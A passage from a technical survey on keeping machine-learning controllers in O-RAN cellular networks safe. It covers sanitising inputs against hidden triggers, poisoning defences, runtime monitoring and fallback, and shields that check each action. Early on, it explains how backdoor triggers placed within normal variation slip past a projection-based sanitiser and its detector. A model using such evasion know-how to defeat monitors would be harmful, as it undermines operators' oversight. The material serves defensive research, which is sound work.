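ORAN-DEFEND applies sanitisation to hidden triggers and does not require access to the model's internals. The operator first runs the model in a trusted environment, such as a test cell, and records clean measurements. Software finds the directions in which these measurements usually vary together. On the live network, it removes any variation outside those directions:

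cleaned input = μ + *P*(*s* − μ)

Here *s* is the reported set of measurements, μ is the average of the clean ones, and *P* is the projection onto the usual directions.

For example, suppose a cell's load and its number of connected phones, each as a percentage of its maximum, are always equal. Accurate reports then lie on the diagonal of a graph of one against the other, and the cleaning moves any other report to the nearest point on that diagonal. If a trigger changes true values of 50 and 50 to 30 and 70, the cleaning restores 50 and 50. But if the trigger changes them to 30 and 30, the false report is already on the diagonal, so the cleaning leaves it unchanged.

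Uddin and colleagues tested the method on recorded data from the Colosseum emulator, using eight measurements over 20 time steps and four kinds of hidden trigger. It restored the model's full performance and stopped at least 99.5 percent of the attacks. However, the researchers had confined these triggers to the directions that the method removes. When they let the triggers overlap with normal variation, recovery declined as the overlap grew, and the accompanying detector eventually did no better than chance. A more flexible classifier could still distinguish triggered inputs from normal ones perfectly, so better detection seems possible.

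Cleaning can also remove real effects from the measurements. If the clean recordings include no sudden crowds, the software may flag part of the first crowd's effect as suspicious and remove it before the data reaches the cell-sleep model. *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN* (2023) reports good protection from a similar method, a neural network that compresses the measurements and suppresses outliers before they reach a controller. That method seems to carry the same risk.

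The system in *Towards Secure Intelligent O-RAN Architecture* (2024) tries to avoid relying on a single model by picking one of four at random for each input. The models decide which service requests to admit. An attack cut admissions by 87 percent without this protection and by 21 percent with it. The researchers assumed that the attacker could corrupt only one of the four models. A quarter of 87 is about 22, so the improvement is roughly what we would expect from this assumption alone. If all four models had learned from the same poisoned data, switching between them might not help.

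### Three defences in one controller

The framework by Alimohammadi and colleagues combines three defences in the faster RIC:

1. A message inspector searches each incoming E2 message for patterns that belong to known attacks.
2. A measurement detector uses a neural network to look for falsified KPMs, based on the last ten records from each phone.
3. An integrity check compares each running xApp's code in memory with a trusted copy, a procedure known as attestation.

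The researchers tested the framework with an open-source controller and a commercial emulator that supplied the base stations and phones.

| Defence | Detection in the tests | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Message inspector | 100% of 100 known patterns | 0.13 ms on average for a routine report |
| Measurement detector | 98.0–99.4% of falsified records, with 0.01–0.02% false alarms | 0.15 ms per record |
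| Integrity check | Every injection of new code | About 0.67 ms per megabyte of xApp |

The message inspector was bound to score perfectly because the test used the patterns on the inspector's own list. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could write a message that matches none of those patterns.

The measurement detector's test was harder, but the detector had been trained on the same kind of falsification it then had to detect. The false records also exaggerated phones' activity, by factors of 1.2 to 1.5. The experiment did not include records that make a busy cell look idle, which are more dangerous for a cell-sleep model. A real crowd would also raise activity, so the detector might flag it as an attack. The researchers add that the detector may miss slow, subtle changes.

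Even a low false-alarm rate can produce thousands of false alarms a day. If 500 phones each produce one record a second, they produce 43.2 million records a day, and a rate of 0.01 percent means about 4,300 false alarms. This matters little if the controller only discards the records, but more if it blocks a base station after a large deviation, which the framework also allows. An attacker could then falsify a few reports to get an honest base station blocked.

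The integrity check detects changes to an xApp after installation by comparing it with a trusted copy. *rApp/xApp Attestation* (Alimohammadi, Şahin and colleagues, 2026) reports that O-RAN's specifications don't require such a check. The paper's prototype took less than 40 milliseconds. But a model that already had a hidden trigger when installed would pass every time, because the trusted copy contains the trigger too. An attacker who controls the xApp might also use a clean copy of the code to answer the check while running something else.

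Together, the message inspector and the measurement detector delayed data by an average of 7 milliseconds with 50 phones and 77 milliseconds with 500. Those delays are acceptable for an xApp that acts once a second. If the delay kept growing in proportion to the number of phones, it would reach a full second at about 6,500 phones, unless the operator added computing power. The framework lets very fast xApps read unchecked measurements, so they go without this protection even though they have the least time for any other safeguard.

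None of these defences can guarantee that the cell-sleep model's inputs are free from manipulation. The operator can still reduce the harm by limiting the model's actions, for example by setting a maximum number of sleeping cells in a district. These limits apply whether or not anyone detects the attack.

### The energy cost of defences

Defences use electricity, which matters when the function they protect is meant to save electricity. Losada and colleagues measured how much electricity one defence against poisoning uses. The defence divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each and takes the answer most models give, so a poisoned example can influence only one model's vote.

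With 15 models, the defence kept accuracy at around 80 percent. When up to 15 percent of the data were poisoned, fewer than 1 percent of the targeted examples received a wrong label. When 40 percent were poisoned, the figure rose to 28 percent. The amount of poisoned data had no clear effect on energy use, but a run with 500 models used over 200 watt-hours more than a run with 15, an increase of more than 10 percent.

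An operator would hardly notice an extra 200 watt-hours, about the energy needed to keep one cell active for an hour. The operator would also have no reason to choose 500 models, since accuracy with that setting was only about 50 percent.

However, the measurement is a weak guide to energy use in a cellular network. The models classified small photographs of objects such as animals and vehicles, not network data. The measurement compares two settings of the defence, so it does not show how much more energy the defence uses than ordinary training. It also excludes defences that run all the time, such as a detector that examines a record from every phone every second.

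### Testbeds and operators' networks

All these attack and defence results come from simulators, emulators, recorded data or laboratory testbeds. Lu and colleagues do mention poisoning and backdoor attacks by Lacava and colleagues on a live O-RAN deployment, but Uddin and colleagues describe what appears to be the same work as a testbed experiment.

None of these papers reports a confirmed attack on an ML inference function in an operator's network. The real incidents that Gajjar and colleagues cite are data breaches. A configuration error at Virgin Media O2 in Britain exposed the locations of customers' phones, intruders at NTT Com in Japan gained access to information from nearly 18,000 organisations, and malware at SK Telecom in South Korea led to a leak of about 27 million user records. These incidents make it plausible that an attacker could reach an operator's measurements, but they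 do not show that anyone has used such access to mislead a model. An operator might also fail to recognise such an attack, because a booster put to sleep by a false report looks much like one put to sleep by a bad forecast.

There is also little research on some of the systems an attacker might target. *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN* (Villa, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) matches the threats listed in O-RAN's specifications with published experiments. Its collection includes little or no experimental work on the distributed unit, the cloud platform or the management system (where a cell-sleep rApp would run), although each has dozens of listed threats.

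## Monitoring a model in service and replacing it when it fails

If a booster cell goes to sleep at the wrong moment, its phones can lose service whether the cause was drift, a conflict between applications or a false load report. Runtime protection therefore has to limit the harm before anyone knows the cause. It has five tasks:

1. Notice unfamiliar inputs, which the model may handle badly.
2. Notice bad outputs, such as forecasts that turn out to be wrong.
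3. Stop harmful actions before they reach the network.
4. Restore safe service, usually through a fallback.
5. Keep a record of what the model did and under what conditions.

Stopping harmful actions in time takes an action check, which examines each proposed action separately. The other tasks fall to monitoring, fallback and logging.

### Comparing outputs with later measurements

Clause 6.5 of TS 28.105 covers models in live use. The basic method is to collect the inference function's outputs and compare them with what the network later measures. If the cell-sleep model forecasts a load of 60 percent on a coverage cell and the cell then reports 75 percent, the error is 15 percentage points. If a consumer has acted on the output, ETSI also wants the network's performance evaluated, because an accurate forecast can still lead to a harmful action.

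The management system can repeat this evaluation periodically. ETSI suggests basing the interval on how fast the network changes, and the operator can set it for each model. An operator that does not know which technical indicators to use can instead state a policy, for example that dropped calls matter more than energy, and the management system translates it into measurements.

Operators can also set performance thresholds that trigger retraining. Retraining suits gradual drift, but it is too slow when a model is already cutting off phones, because the new version has to be trained and should go through the sandbox again. For urgent cases, ETSI lists deactivating the model or replacing it with another. The operator can do this itself or set a policy that lets the management system do it automatically.

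When an operator requests an updated model, it can specify a minimum performance and a maximum time for the update. The management system should report the expected gain before the update and the achieved gain afterwards. If the expected gain was 5 percentage points and the achieved gain is 1, the operator can use the difference to assess the supplier's tests as well as the model.

Not all of these requirements are mandatory. In ETSI's documents, "shall" marks an obligation and "should" a recommendation. The management system *shall* let the operator obtain a model's outputs and performance evaluations, but the requirement to let the operator deactivate the inference function uses *should*. A product could therefore comply while giving the operator good evidence that a model is failing but no standard way to switch it off.

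### How long a fault can run

Suppose the operator evaluates a model every 15 minutes and deactivates it after three consecutive breaches of a threshold. A fault that starts just after an evaluation will then last about 45 minutes. In that time, an xApp in a one-second loop makes 2,700 bad decisions per cell, while an rApp that decides once an hour may make only one.

The operator could deactivate the model at the first breach, which would cut the maximum to 900 decisions but cause more false alarms. If a healthy model breaches the threshold by chance in 5 percent of evaluations, it will cause almost five false alarms a day. Requiring three breaches in a row would reduce this to about one every 12 weeks if the breaches were independent, but they often won't be, since one football match can raise the forecasting error for two hours.

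Intermittent faults take longer to catch. If a fault causes a breach in only half of the evaluations, it takes 14 evaluations on average to get three breaches in a row. That is three and a half hours, or 12,600 decisions in the one-second loop.

Using two thresholds is a reasonable compromise. A small deterioration triggers fallback only if it persists for three evaluations, while a large one, such as a tenfold rise in dropped calls, triggers it at once. Even so, this cannot prevent the first 900 decisions, so a fast function also needs action checks.

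### What later measurements miss

An operator can check a forecast for the next hour only when the hour is over. If the operator monitors only the forecasting error, the 45 minutes in the example therefore become an hour and 45 minutes. Measurements such as dropped calls are available sooner, but many things besides a bad forecast affect them.

Sometimes the model's action prevents the operator from observing the outcome the model predicted. If the model forecasts a load of 10 percent on a booster and puts it to sleep, the booster records zero load whether the true demand was 10 percent or 40. If the operator evaluates the model only on boosters that stayed awake, the evaluation leaves out every decision that could have cut a user off.

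The operator can recover some of this information by keeping a random sample of boosters awake when the model would put them to sleep. If 10,000 boosters would each sleep six hours a night, a 2 percent sample provides 1,200 cell-hours of true demand measurements per night. At two cents an hour, the sample costs $24 a night. Phones connected to these boosters can also report whether they receive a usable signal from any other cell, which would reveal coverage holes. This sampling is safe because keeping a booster awake doesn't harm service. An xApp that divides capacity between network slices has no equally harmless option, because any capacity it holds back for a comparison is taken from some users.

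Network-wide averages can hide local harm, as with the forecasting errors around the new stadium. If a faulty model raises the share of dropped calls from 0.5 percent to 10 percent in 20 of 10,000 equally busy cells, the network-wide rate rises only to 0.52 percent.

Checking each cell separately finds the 20 bad cells but produces false alarms. Evaluating 10,000 cells 96 times a day takes 960,000 checks, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent would produce 960 false alarms a day. Counting how many cells breach their thresholds at the same time may work better. In a healthy network, about ten would do so by chance at each evaluation. If the cells are independent, the standard deviation is about three, and a count of 30 would be very unlikely. After an alarm, the operator can check which cells are in breach and whether they are close together.

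### Finding the model responsible

An operator may have a dozen models in service when dropped calls start to rise. ETSI recommends that the management system help the operator identify which models may be causing the increase, but does not specify a method.

The operator's main aid in tracing a fault to a model is the inference history, which records each model's outputs and the context in which it produced them, such as the time, traffic conditions and weather. The operator can also ask which actions were carried out as a result. If calls started to drop at 10:05 p.m. around three boosters that the cell-sleep model had put to sleep at 10 p.m., that model is a likely cause. If the boosters were awake all evening, the cause is probably something else.

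The monitoring record needs to include the inputs as the model received them, the model's version, the output, the action that reached the network and any fallback in force. Without the inputs, the operator could not later tell a bad forecast from a false load report. Functions that make decisions infrequently need little storage. At one kilobyte per decision, hourly decisions for 10,000 boosters take up 240 megabytes a day. An xApp making a decision every second for each of 10,000 cells would produce 864 gigabytes a day, so the operator might keep full records only for the minutes around an alarm.

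ETSI also provides for explanations of individual outputs, for example by identifying the inputs that mattered most. An operator could use them when deciding whether to deactivate a model or return to an earlier version. If an explanation shows that a model put a booster to sleep at 10 p.m. mainly because of the time of day, with almost no weight on the current load, the model is likely to fail on any evening with unusual traffic.

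If the history does not show which model is at fault, the operator can switch models off and see whether the problem stops. Testing ten models one at a time, for 45 minutes each, could take seven and a half hours. Switching off half of the remaining candidates at a time would take at most four rounds, or three hours, but works only if a single model is at fault. When two applications conflict, switching off either one can end the problem, and the operator then has to decide which one to keep.

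### Monitoring models on the radio interface

3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2023) examined, for Release 18, models that help a phone and a base station communicate over NR, the 5G radio technology. In Release 19, 3GPP lists three uses for these models: choosing the direction of a radio beam, predicting the state of the radio channel, and locating phones.

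Beam selection shows how monitoring works. A base station might have 32 beams pointing in different directions. Without a model, the phone measures all 32 and reports the best. With a model, the phone measures perhaps eight, a 75 percent reduction, and the model predicts which of the 32 is best.

Checking a prediction means measuring the other 24 beams, which is the work the model was supposed to save. If the phone measured all 32 beams every twentieth time, it would measure 9.2 beams on average, still a saving of 71 percent. The results are available almost immediately, and if the predictions are poor, the base station can return to measuring every beam. This fallback uses some capacity but cannot leave a street without coverage, so radio-interface models are much easier to supervise than the cell-sleep model.

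The model can run at either end of the link, which complicates monitoring. According to 3GPP, if the model runs on the network side, the base station calculates the performance metrics. The phone supplies only the requested measurements and is not informed of the base station's decisions. If the model runs in the phone, the base station still initiates the monitoring and makes the management decisions, even if the phone's manufacturer supplied the model.

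Release 19 also has a procedure for checking in advance whether a phone's model suits the current conditions. The base station can send an identifier that represents conditions on the network side. The phone compares these conditions with its own and with the models it has available, then reports which functions apply. If the base station sends no identifier, 3GPP lets the phone's designers decide how to determine which functions apply.

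A cell-sleep function could use a similar check, since TS 28.105 has fields for the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is expected to run. An operator could use these fields to block a model trained on weekdays from running on Sundays. But the check only catches changes that somebody has thought to describe, so it would miss a sudden crowd on a Tuesday.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

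A detector for unfamiliar inputs compares what the model is receiving with what it received in training. Because it does not wait for an outcome, it can raise an alarm before the model does any harm. The simplest version checks whether each value falls within its training range. If the coverage cell never exceeded 80 percent load in the training data, a reading of 90 percent is unfamiliar. A range check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a load of 60 percent at 4 a.m.

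In an early test in networking, Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added detectors to Pensieve, the simulator-trained video-streaming controller from the Puffer trial. When a detector signalled too much uncertainty, the system switched to a simple rule based on how much video the viewer had buffered.

They compared three signals of uncertainty:

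- **Novelty of the inputs.** A one-class support vector machine, a method that learns a boundary around most of the training data, classified recent connection speeds as familiar or unfamiliar. Three unfamiliar results in a row triggered the switch.
- **Disagreement between controllers.** The researchers trained five copies of Pensieve that differed only in their random starting values, and measured how far their choices diverged.
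- **Disagreement between value estimates.** They trained five neural networks to estimate the future reward from the current state, and measured how far the estimates diverged.

For both kinds of disagreement, they discarded the two most extreme outputs and triggered the switch only if the variation over the last five steps repeatedly exceeded a threshold. They set these thresholds so that all three detectors performed equally well in familiar conditions.

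The tests used six sets of connection speeds, two from real mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. When training and test data came from the same set, the protected versions of Pensieve did better than the simple rule but worse than unprotected Pensieve, because they sometimes switched unnecessarily. In the other 30 combinations, where training and test data came from different sets, unprotected Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than choosing at random.

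| Signal | Time per decision | Result in unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the inputs | About 0.5 ms | Best average and best worst case |
| Disagreement between controllers | About 3 ms | Average worse than choosing at random |
| Disagreement between value estimates | About 4 ms | Highest single result |

All three had better average, median and worst results than unprotected Pensieve. Rotman and colleagues suspect that measuring disagreement between controllers worked poorly because several different policies can be equally good. The five copies would then disagree even in familiar conditions, and the threshold would have to be too tolerant to catch real problems.

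The detectors are fast enough for an xApp, but the experiment emulated single video connections, and a cell-sleep model's inputs are more complicated. Rotman and colleagues also measured video quality rather than how often each detector raised a false alarm or missed a change. Those error rates are available for Alimohammadi and colleagues' measurement detector, which missed at most 2 percent of false records and wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of true ones, but it would probably do worse in conditions that nobody anticipated when training it.

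How good a detector has to be depends on what a false alarm costs. Suppose conditions are unfamiliar in 2 percent of cell-hours, and a detector flags 95 percent of those hours and 5 percent of ordinary ones. In a network of 10,000 boosters, the daily figures would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar cell-hours | 4,560 | 240 |
| Ordinary cell-hours | 11,760 | 223,440 |

About 72 percent of the alarms are false, which would be too many if an engineer had to investigate each one. But if each alarm only keeps the booster awake for an hour, the false alarms cost at most $235 a day. The operator should probably make this detector more sensitive, since the 240 missed hours are far more worrying than the false alarms. An xApp that switches to a much worse controller at every alarm would need a stricter threshold.

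Real drift, such as the cinema's new late showing, can escape all of these detectors. The inputs resemble the training data, and five models trained on the old data would all predict that the load is about to fall. The operator finds out only when the forecast is wrong. TS 28.105 lets a consumer request a confidence score with each decision, but the score can be just as high when the late showing makes the forecast wrong.

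In He and colleagues' more recent design for O-RAN, a controller takes an action only if its uncertainty score and its predicted risk of breaking a service agreement are both below set limits and several other conditions are met. A digital twin runs alongside the live network and prepares fallbacks for rare events such as sudden crowds or several cells failing together. If the twin drifts too far from the network, the controller continues without it under more conservative limits. In a multi-cell simulation, the design reduced resource use by an average of 8.83 percent across three network slices. That figure measures the whole system's efficiency, not how reliably the uncertainty score detects unfamiliar conditions.

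### Choosing a fallback

A model can also need replacing even if it has not malfunctioned. 3GPP's *Add use case and requirements for ML fallback management*, a draft proposal, notes that operators activate machine learning on the assumption that it will improve the network, although the benefit is hard to assess before use. The draft treats both poor performance and energy consumption as possible reasons for fallback. An example would be a cell-sleep model whose computation uses more electricity than the model saves.

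When a model is making the network worse, ETSI's two options are to bring back an earlier model that performed better or to run the network without machine learning. The change should not interrupt service. A reinforcement learning agent might behave unexpectedly while exploring, and the example responses are switching to a method without reinforcement learning, going back to the last time step, and ending the learning process.

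| Fallback for the cell-sleep model | When it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | The fault arrived with the latest update | If the network has changed, the earlier model may be even more out of date |
| Fixed rule | The fault is in the model or its training data | Its thresholds may be out of date, and it may rely on the same false reports |
| Settings from the last time step | The latest action caused the harm | Earlier bad actions remain in force |
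| All boosters awake | Nobody knows the cause | It uses more energy and moves many phones |

Keeping all 10,000 boosters awake costs at most $200 an hour, so an operator can afford to do it first and look for the cause afterwards. It also does not depend on load reports, so it is the best choice if someone may have falsified them.

3GPP defines deactivating a model as disabling the function's inference capability, which stops new decisions but does not reverse old ones. If the model has put 40 boosters to sleep when the operator deactivates it, they stay asleep until something else wakes them. He et al. address this by pairing every action in their system with another that undoes it.

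The controller that takes over may not be able to handle the state the model left the network in. Suppose a district has one coverage cell and four boosters. The old rule never let more than one booster sleep, so waking one every 15 minutes was enough when the coverage cell was overloaded. Now the model has put all four to sleep, and a crowd has pushed demand on the coverage cell to 150 percent of its capacity. Each booster can absorb 20 percentage points of that demand.

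| Time after fallback | Boosters awake | Demand on the coverage cell |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 0 | 150% |
| 0 minutes | 1 | 130% |
| 15 minutes | 2 | 110% |
| 30 minutes | 3 | 90% |

A cell can stay overloaded for half an hour after control passes from a failed model to the old rule, even if that rule worked without trouble for years. The rule has only handled situations that its own decisions created, so it may not cope with the state the model leaves behind. An operator can test for this in the sandbox by letting the model run, interrupting it when it is performing worst and handing control to the rule.

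The fallback rule also needs maintenance. If traffic has doubled since the operator last used the rule, its thresholds are probably wrong, and the engineers who understood them may have left. Running the rule in shadow mode alongside the model would show whether the rule's decisions still make sense.

### When to switch back

After a fallback, the network's measurements usually improve. This shows that the fallback is working, not that the model has recovered. If an automatic system restores the model because the measurements have improved, it will bring back the fault.

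Suppose the monitor takes 45 minutes to detect the fault and restores the model after one good hour. The fault then returns every hour and 45 minutes and is active for more than ten hours a day. Each switch also moves phones between cells and can interrupt connections. The daily average might look only moderately bad even though subscribers in the district repeatedly lose service.

Doubling the wait after each failure, from one hour to two, four and so on, would cut the time under the fault to less than four hours on the first day. He et al. use hysteresis, requiring stronger evidence to reverse a decision than to keep it. This prevents rapid switching when a measurement hovers around a threshold, but it would not stop the slower cycle here, because the measurements really are good while the fallback is in control.

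It is safer to restore the model only when its forecasts are accurate again or someone has found and corrected the fault. After the fallback, the operator can leave the model in shadow mode and check its forecasts against the measurements, which are more complete than usual if all the boosters are awake. If two or three automatic restorations fail, an engineer should have to approve the next one.

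### AT&T's protect mode

An outage at the US operator AT&T Mobility on 22 February 2024, which did not involve machine learning, shows how much harm a protective mechanism can do. According to the US telecoms regulator's *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings* (FCC, 2024), an employee added a misconfigured piece of equipment to the network at 2:42 a.m. during routine maintenance. Equipment further along passed the error on, which triggered "protect mode", an automatic response meant to stop faults from spreading to other systems. By 2:45, protect mode had disconnected every device from voice and 5G data services across the country.

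The AT&T outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 92 million calls, including more than 25,000 to emergency services. Phones could still make emergency calls if they reached another operator's network, but not while attached to AT&T's towers.

Protect mode isolated the fault but left subscribers with no service. Without it, the error might have damaged other systems and taken longer to repair, though the FCC does not estimate what would have happened. The FCC concludes that proper controls in the equipment next to the faulty element would have prevented the outage, so a much smaller intervention would have been enough. Similarly, an operator with a faulty cell-sleep model in one district would do better to replace it there than to shut down automation everywhere.

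Recovery took much longer than detection. AT&T needed almost two hours to reverse the change. When protect mode ended, all the disconnected devices tried to register again at once and overloaded the registration systems. Engineers shut off access to congested systems and restarted others, but registrations did not return to normal until 12:30 p.m., and restoring full service took more than 12 hours. The FCC faults AT&T for configuring protect mode without preparing for the congestion that would follow.

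Waking thousands of boosters at once could cause a smaller surge of the same kind, as phones move from the coverage cells to the boosters. An operator could wake them in groups, for example 20 groups one minute apart, starting where coverage cells are most overloaded. AT&T similarly restored the network for emergency responders first, by 5 a.m.

In a November 2024 notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Encourages Communications Service Providers to Implement*, the FCC said that established good practice would probably have prevented or reduced the AT&T outage. Its recommendations include a documented plan for reversing each change, trials in a laboratory that simulates the target network and its load, and tests after the change. An operator can apply all of these to a model's fallback, as long as the trial continues until every phone has service again, which at AT&T took ten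 hours after the rollback.

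## Checking actions before they reach the network

An action check can prevent harm by admitting, changing or refusing each proposed action, whereas monitoring can only stop harm after it has begun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* places these fast checks next to the controller and leaves slower what-if evaluation to a digital twin. The simplest checks compare an action with a fixed limit, others apply rules about the service that the network must provide, and the most complex predict the action's effects.

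### Fixed limits

A fixed limit applies to every proposed action, regardless of how the model produced it. For the cell-sleep model, an operator might allow at most two sleeping boosters in a district, no sleep commands between 5 and 11 p.m., and no more than one sleep command a minute. Software can check all three limits in microseconds, and false load reports do not affect the checks.

Limiting the rate of actions also makes monitoring more effective. In the earlier example, the operator took 45 minutes to detect a fault and deactivate the model. At one sleep command a minute, a faulty model could put about 45 boosters to sleep in that time. Without the limit, it could put thousands to sleep in the first minute.

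The controller by He and colleagues combines limits of this kind with checks on uncertainty and risk. It caps the number of cells one action may affect and the number of recent actions. If a proposal exceeds a limit, the controller tries a smaller step or waits, and after repeated failures it returns to a tested configuration. It also cannot reverse a setting within a certain period unless a safety rule requires it, which would slow a model that keeps switching the same booster off and on. In a simulation with 12 cells and 20 phones, removing all these checks and limits raised energy use, E2 traffic and the number of actions more than any other change the researchers tried. Large actions had side effects that later actions had to correct. The experiment does not show how much the fixed limits contributed, because it removed them together with the other checks.

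Limits on individual settings do not guarantee a usable service. Suppose a phone needs 30 percent of a cell's capacity to get the 2 megabits per second its owner has paid for. Several applications together request 150 percent of the capacity, so the software scales every request down by a third. The cell is now within its physical limit, but the phone gets only 20 percent of the capacity, or 1.3 megabits per second.

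Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in *xTRUCE*, using a simulation with four cells and 20 phones, three of which were guaranteed at least 2 megabits per second. Four xApps proposed targets for service quality, energy, interference and load, and the researchers corrupted the proposals to varying degrees. They compared carrying out the proposals directly, clipping them to the physical limits on power and capacity, and passing them through xTRUCE, an arbiter that also enforces the operator's rules.

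| Method | Steps that broke a physical limit | Steps that broke a guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 85–99% | 30–86% |
| Clipping | 0% | 65–92% |
| xTRUCE | 0% | 0% |

Clipping therefore produced actions that were physically possible but usually left at least one protected phone slower than guaranteed. This happened much less often on a radio testbed with one cell and four devices, where clipping broke the guarantee in at most 9.4 percent of the steps that respected the physical limits.

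### Rules and shields

A shield sits between a model and the network and replaces forbidden actions with permitted ones. Researchers at the equipment maker Ericsson built early shields for antenna tilt. Tilting an antenna further down gives a stronger signal in a smaller area and reduces interference with neighbouring cells, but too much tilt leaves people at the edge without coverage. A reinforcement-learning agent that explores different tilts on a live network could easily cause such a loss of coverage.

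*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation* (Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues, 2020) defines an action as safe if it performs at least as well as a method the operator already trusts. The reinforcement learning agent and one or more trusted methods each propose a change in tilt, and a shield chooses which one to carry out. In one version, a neural network predicts coverage, capacity and signal quality after each proposed change, and the shield chooses the proposal with the best prediction.

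In a simulated city with 21 cells and 2,000 users, the unprotected agent at first performed well below the existing rule, while the shielded agent performed close to it from the start. The researchers also trained the predictor on data from a real network and found similar performance. However, the shield does not account for prediction errors, and it needs a trusted method for comparison. Operators have such methods for tilt but may not have one for a new function.

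Another version of the shield chooses at random between the agent and the trusted method. At first it almost always chooses the trusted method, and it chooses the agent more often as results improve. This reduces the number of risky actions early on, but the shield doesn't check the agent's actions, so it will carry out even a very bad tilt.

*Safe RAN control* (Nikou, Mujumdar and colleagues, 2021) describes software that lets the operator write rules in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always, never or eventually happen. One rule required that signal-to-interference ratio, coverage and quality never all be poor at the same time. The software uses training data to estimate how each action moves the network from one state to another, then searches for sequences that break the rule. It blocks an action that has a 10 percent chance of leading to such a sequence.

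With this shield, the share of safe states in the simulation rose from 76 to 81.6 percent, so more than three-quarters of the unsafe states remained. Under a different rule, the number of unsafe states fell from 994 to 639. A lower blocking threshold would make the shield stricter, but the estimated probabilities may still be wrong, particularly because the software considers only the measurements in the rule. An operator can also write a rule that no available sequence of actions satisfies. When this happened, the researchers had to relax the rule by trial and error.

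Newer systems apply rules to xApps. According to *OpenTwin*, SafetyCopilot (Jawad and colleagues, 2026) screens actions in the near-real-time RIC against hand-written safety rules. SafeSlice, as Xia and colleagues describe it, changes each allocation of capacity to the nearest one that keeps delay within a safe range. In *On AI Verification in Open RAN*, Soundrarajan, Fiandrino and colleagues (2025) propose checking reinforcement-learning agents with decision trees, which produce a result through a short series of simple tests. More thorough verification methods would take too long for an xApp.

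The arbiter in xTRUCE goes further by taking direct control away from the applications. The applications submit targets, and the arbiter works out an action that satisfies the physical limits and the operator's rules. If it cannot meet every target, it gives up the lowest-priority ones first. The rules include the guaranteed speeds and a limit of one cell switched on or off and three phones moved per reconfiguration.

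The arbiter's perfect score in the simulation is partly due to the choice of test conditions. The researchers excluded networks where the guaranteed speeds were physically impossible, and the method assumes that at least one safe action always exists. On a live network, a power cut at a neighbouring site could leave the arbiter with no action that would keep the guarantee.

Calculating an action took a median of 19 to 98 milliseconds for networks of 5 to 30 phones, but at 30 phones the slowest 5 percent of calculations took more than one second. On the testbed, 58 of 540 calculations missed a 100-millisecond deadline. In those cases, the arbiter used a standby action it had already verified, or repeated the previous action if that was still safe. Any check that can run late needs a default like this, because otherwise the network either waits or receives an unchecked command.

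When a function acts slowly, a person has time to check its actions. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes an rApp whose language model can examine the network and propose changes but cannot carry them out. The management system changes a configuration only after an operator explicitly approves the change. Operator approval would suit a plan for the coming night better than hundreds of separate sleep commands, which an engineer would probably soon approve without reading.

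A rule that checks only the current state of the network can permit an action that overloads a cell. For example, a rule might forbid putting a booster to sleep when the coverage cell is more than 60 percent full. If the coverage cell is at 55 percent and the booster's phones need another 50 percent of the coverage cell's capacity, the rule permits the action, and demand rises to 105 percent. To catch this, the check has to predict the load after the action.

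### OpenTwin: predicting the outcome of an action

*OpenTwin* describes a system of the same name that builds a digital twin from the network's live KPMs and uses it to check xApps' actions. The operator sets a maximum rate of wrong approvals, and the system adjusts how strict its checks are to stay within that limit.

#### Inferring the twin from measurements

OpenTwin finds a simulator configuration that would reproduce a network's measurements, whereas most twins start from a hand-built model of the site. It uses a model trained on 300 simulator runs with different known settings to infer those settings from the resulting KPMs. Given KPMs from the live network, the model proposes a configuration. OpenTwin then simulates variations of it and keeps the one whose KPMs best match the real ones.

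Some settings are easy to recover. The average error was 4.4 percent for packet size and 10.8 percent for bandwidth, but over 100 percent for buffer size, the amount of data that can wait for transmission. The buffers in the simulation never came close to filling up, so their maximum size did not affect the measurements. Similarly, a handover threshold cannot be inferred from the KPMs if no phone ever reaches it.

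Many configurations can therefore produce the same measurements. Simulating variations reduced the mismatch in KPMs from 18.9 to 10.3 percent, but only about four of the 11 numerical settings moved closer to their true values. A twin like this could reproduce a quiet network perfectly and still mispredict what happens when the network is crowded and its buffers fill.

#### Calibration and drift detection

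The twin's KPMs still differ from the real ones, so OpenTwin corrects the twin's values as new reports arrive. If the twin shows a load of 50 percent whenever the cell reports 55, the calibrator learns to raise the twin's figure. The calibrator combines two filters, one for gradual change and one that adapts quickly after a sudden jump, and gives more weight to whichever has recently predicted better. Across simulated networks of 4 to 16 cells, calibration reduced the median error from 14.4–34.9 percent to 2.7–6.5 percent.

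Calibration cannot correct every change in the network, so a drift detector decides when to infer the configuration again. It keeps a running score that starts at 1. In a simplified version, each new report multiplies the score by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where *z* is how far the twin's error lies above its usual level, in standard deviations, and δ is the size of shift the detector is looking for. With δ = 1, a normal error (*z* = 0) multiplies the score by 0.61, and an error two standard deviations too high multiplies it by 4.5. Five such errors in a row raise the score above 1,800. OpenTwin averages scores for several values of δ, because nobody knows the size of the next shift in advance.

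The detector raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α, which is 1,000 for α = 0.001. As long as the network has not changed and the errors behave as the theory assumes, the probability that the score ever reaches this threshold before a reset is at most α, however often the system checks it. Ordinary significance tests lack this property. With a false-alarm limit of 5 percent and a check after each of 5,000 reports, OpenTwin's detector raised a false alarm in 2.3 percent of runs, compared with 51.2 percent for an ordinary test.

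#### The gate

OpenTwin uses a simple formula to predict the KPMs resulting from each action an xApp proposes. Running the simulator would take too long, since eight simulated seconds of a network with four cells and six phones take about two minutes. For a sleep command, the formula assigns the cell's traffic to the least busy neighbour, increases that traffic because phones further away need more capacity for the same data, and lowers their signal quality by a fixed amount.

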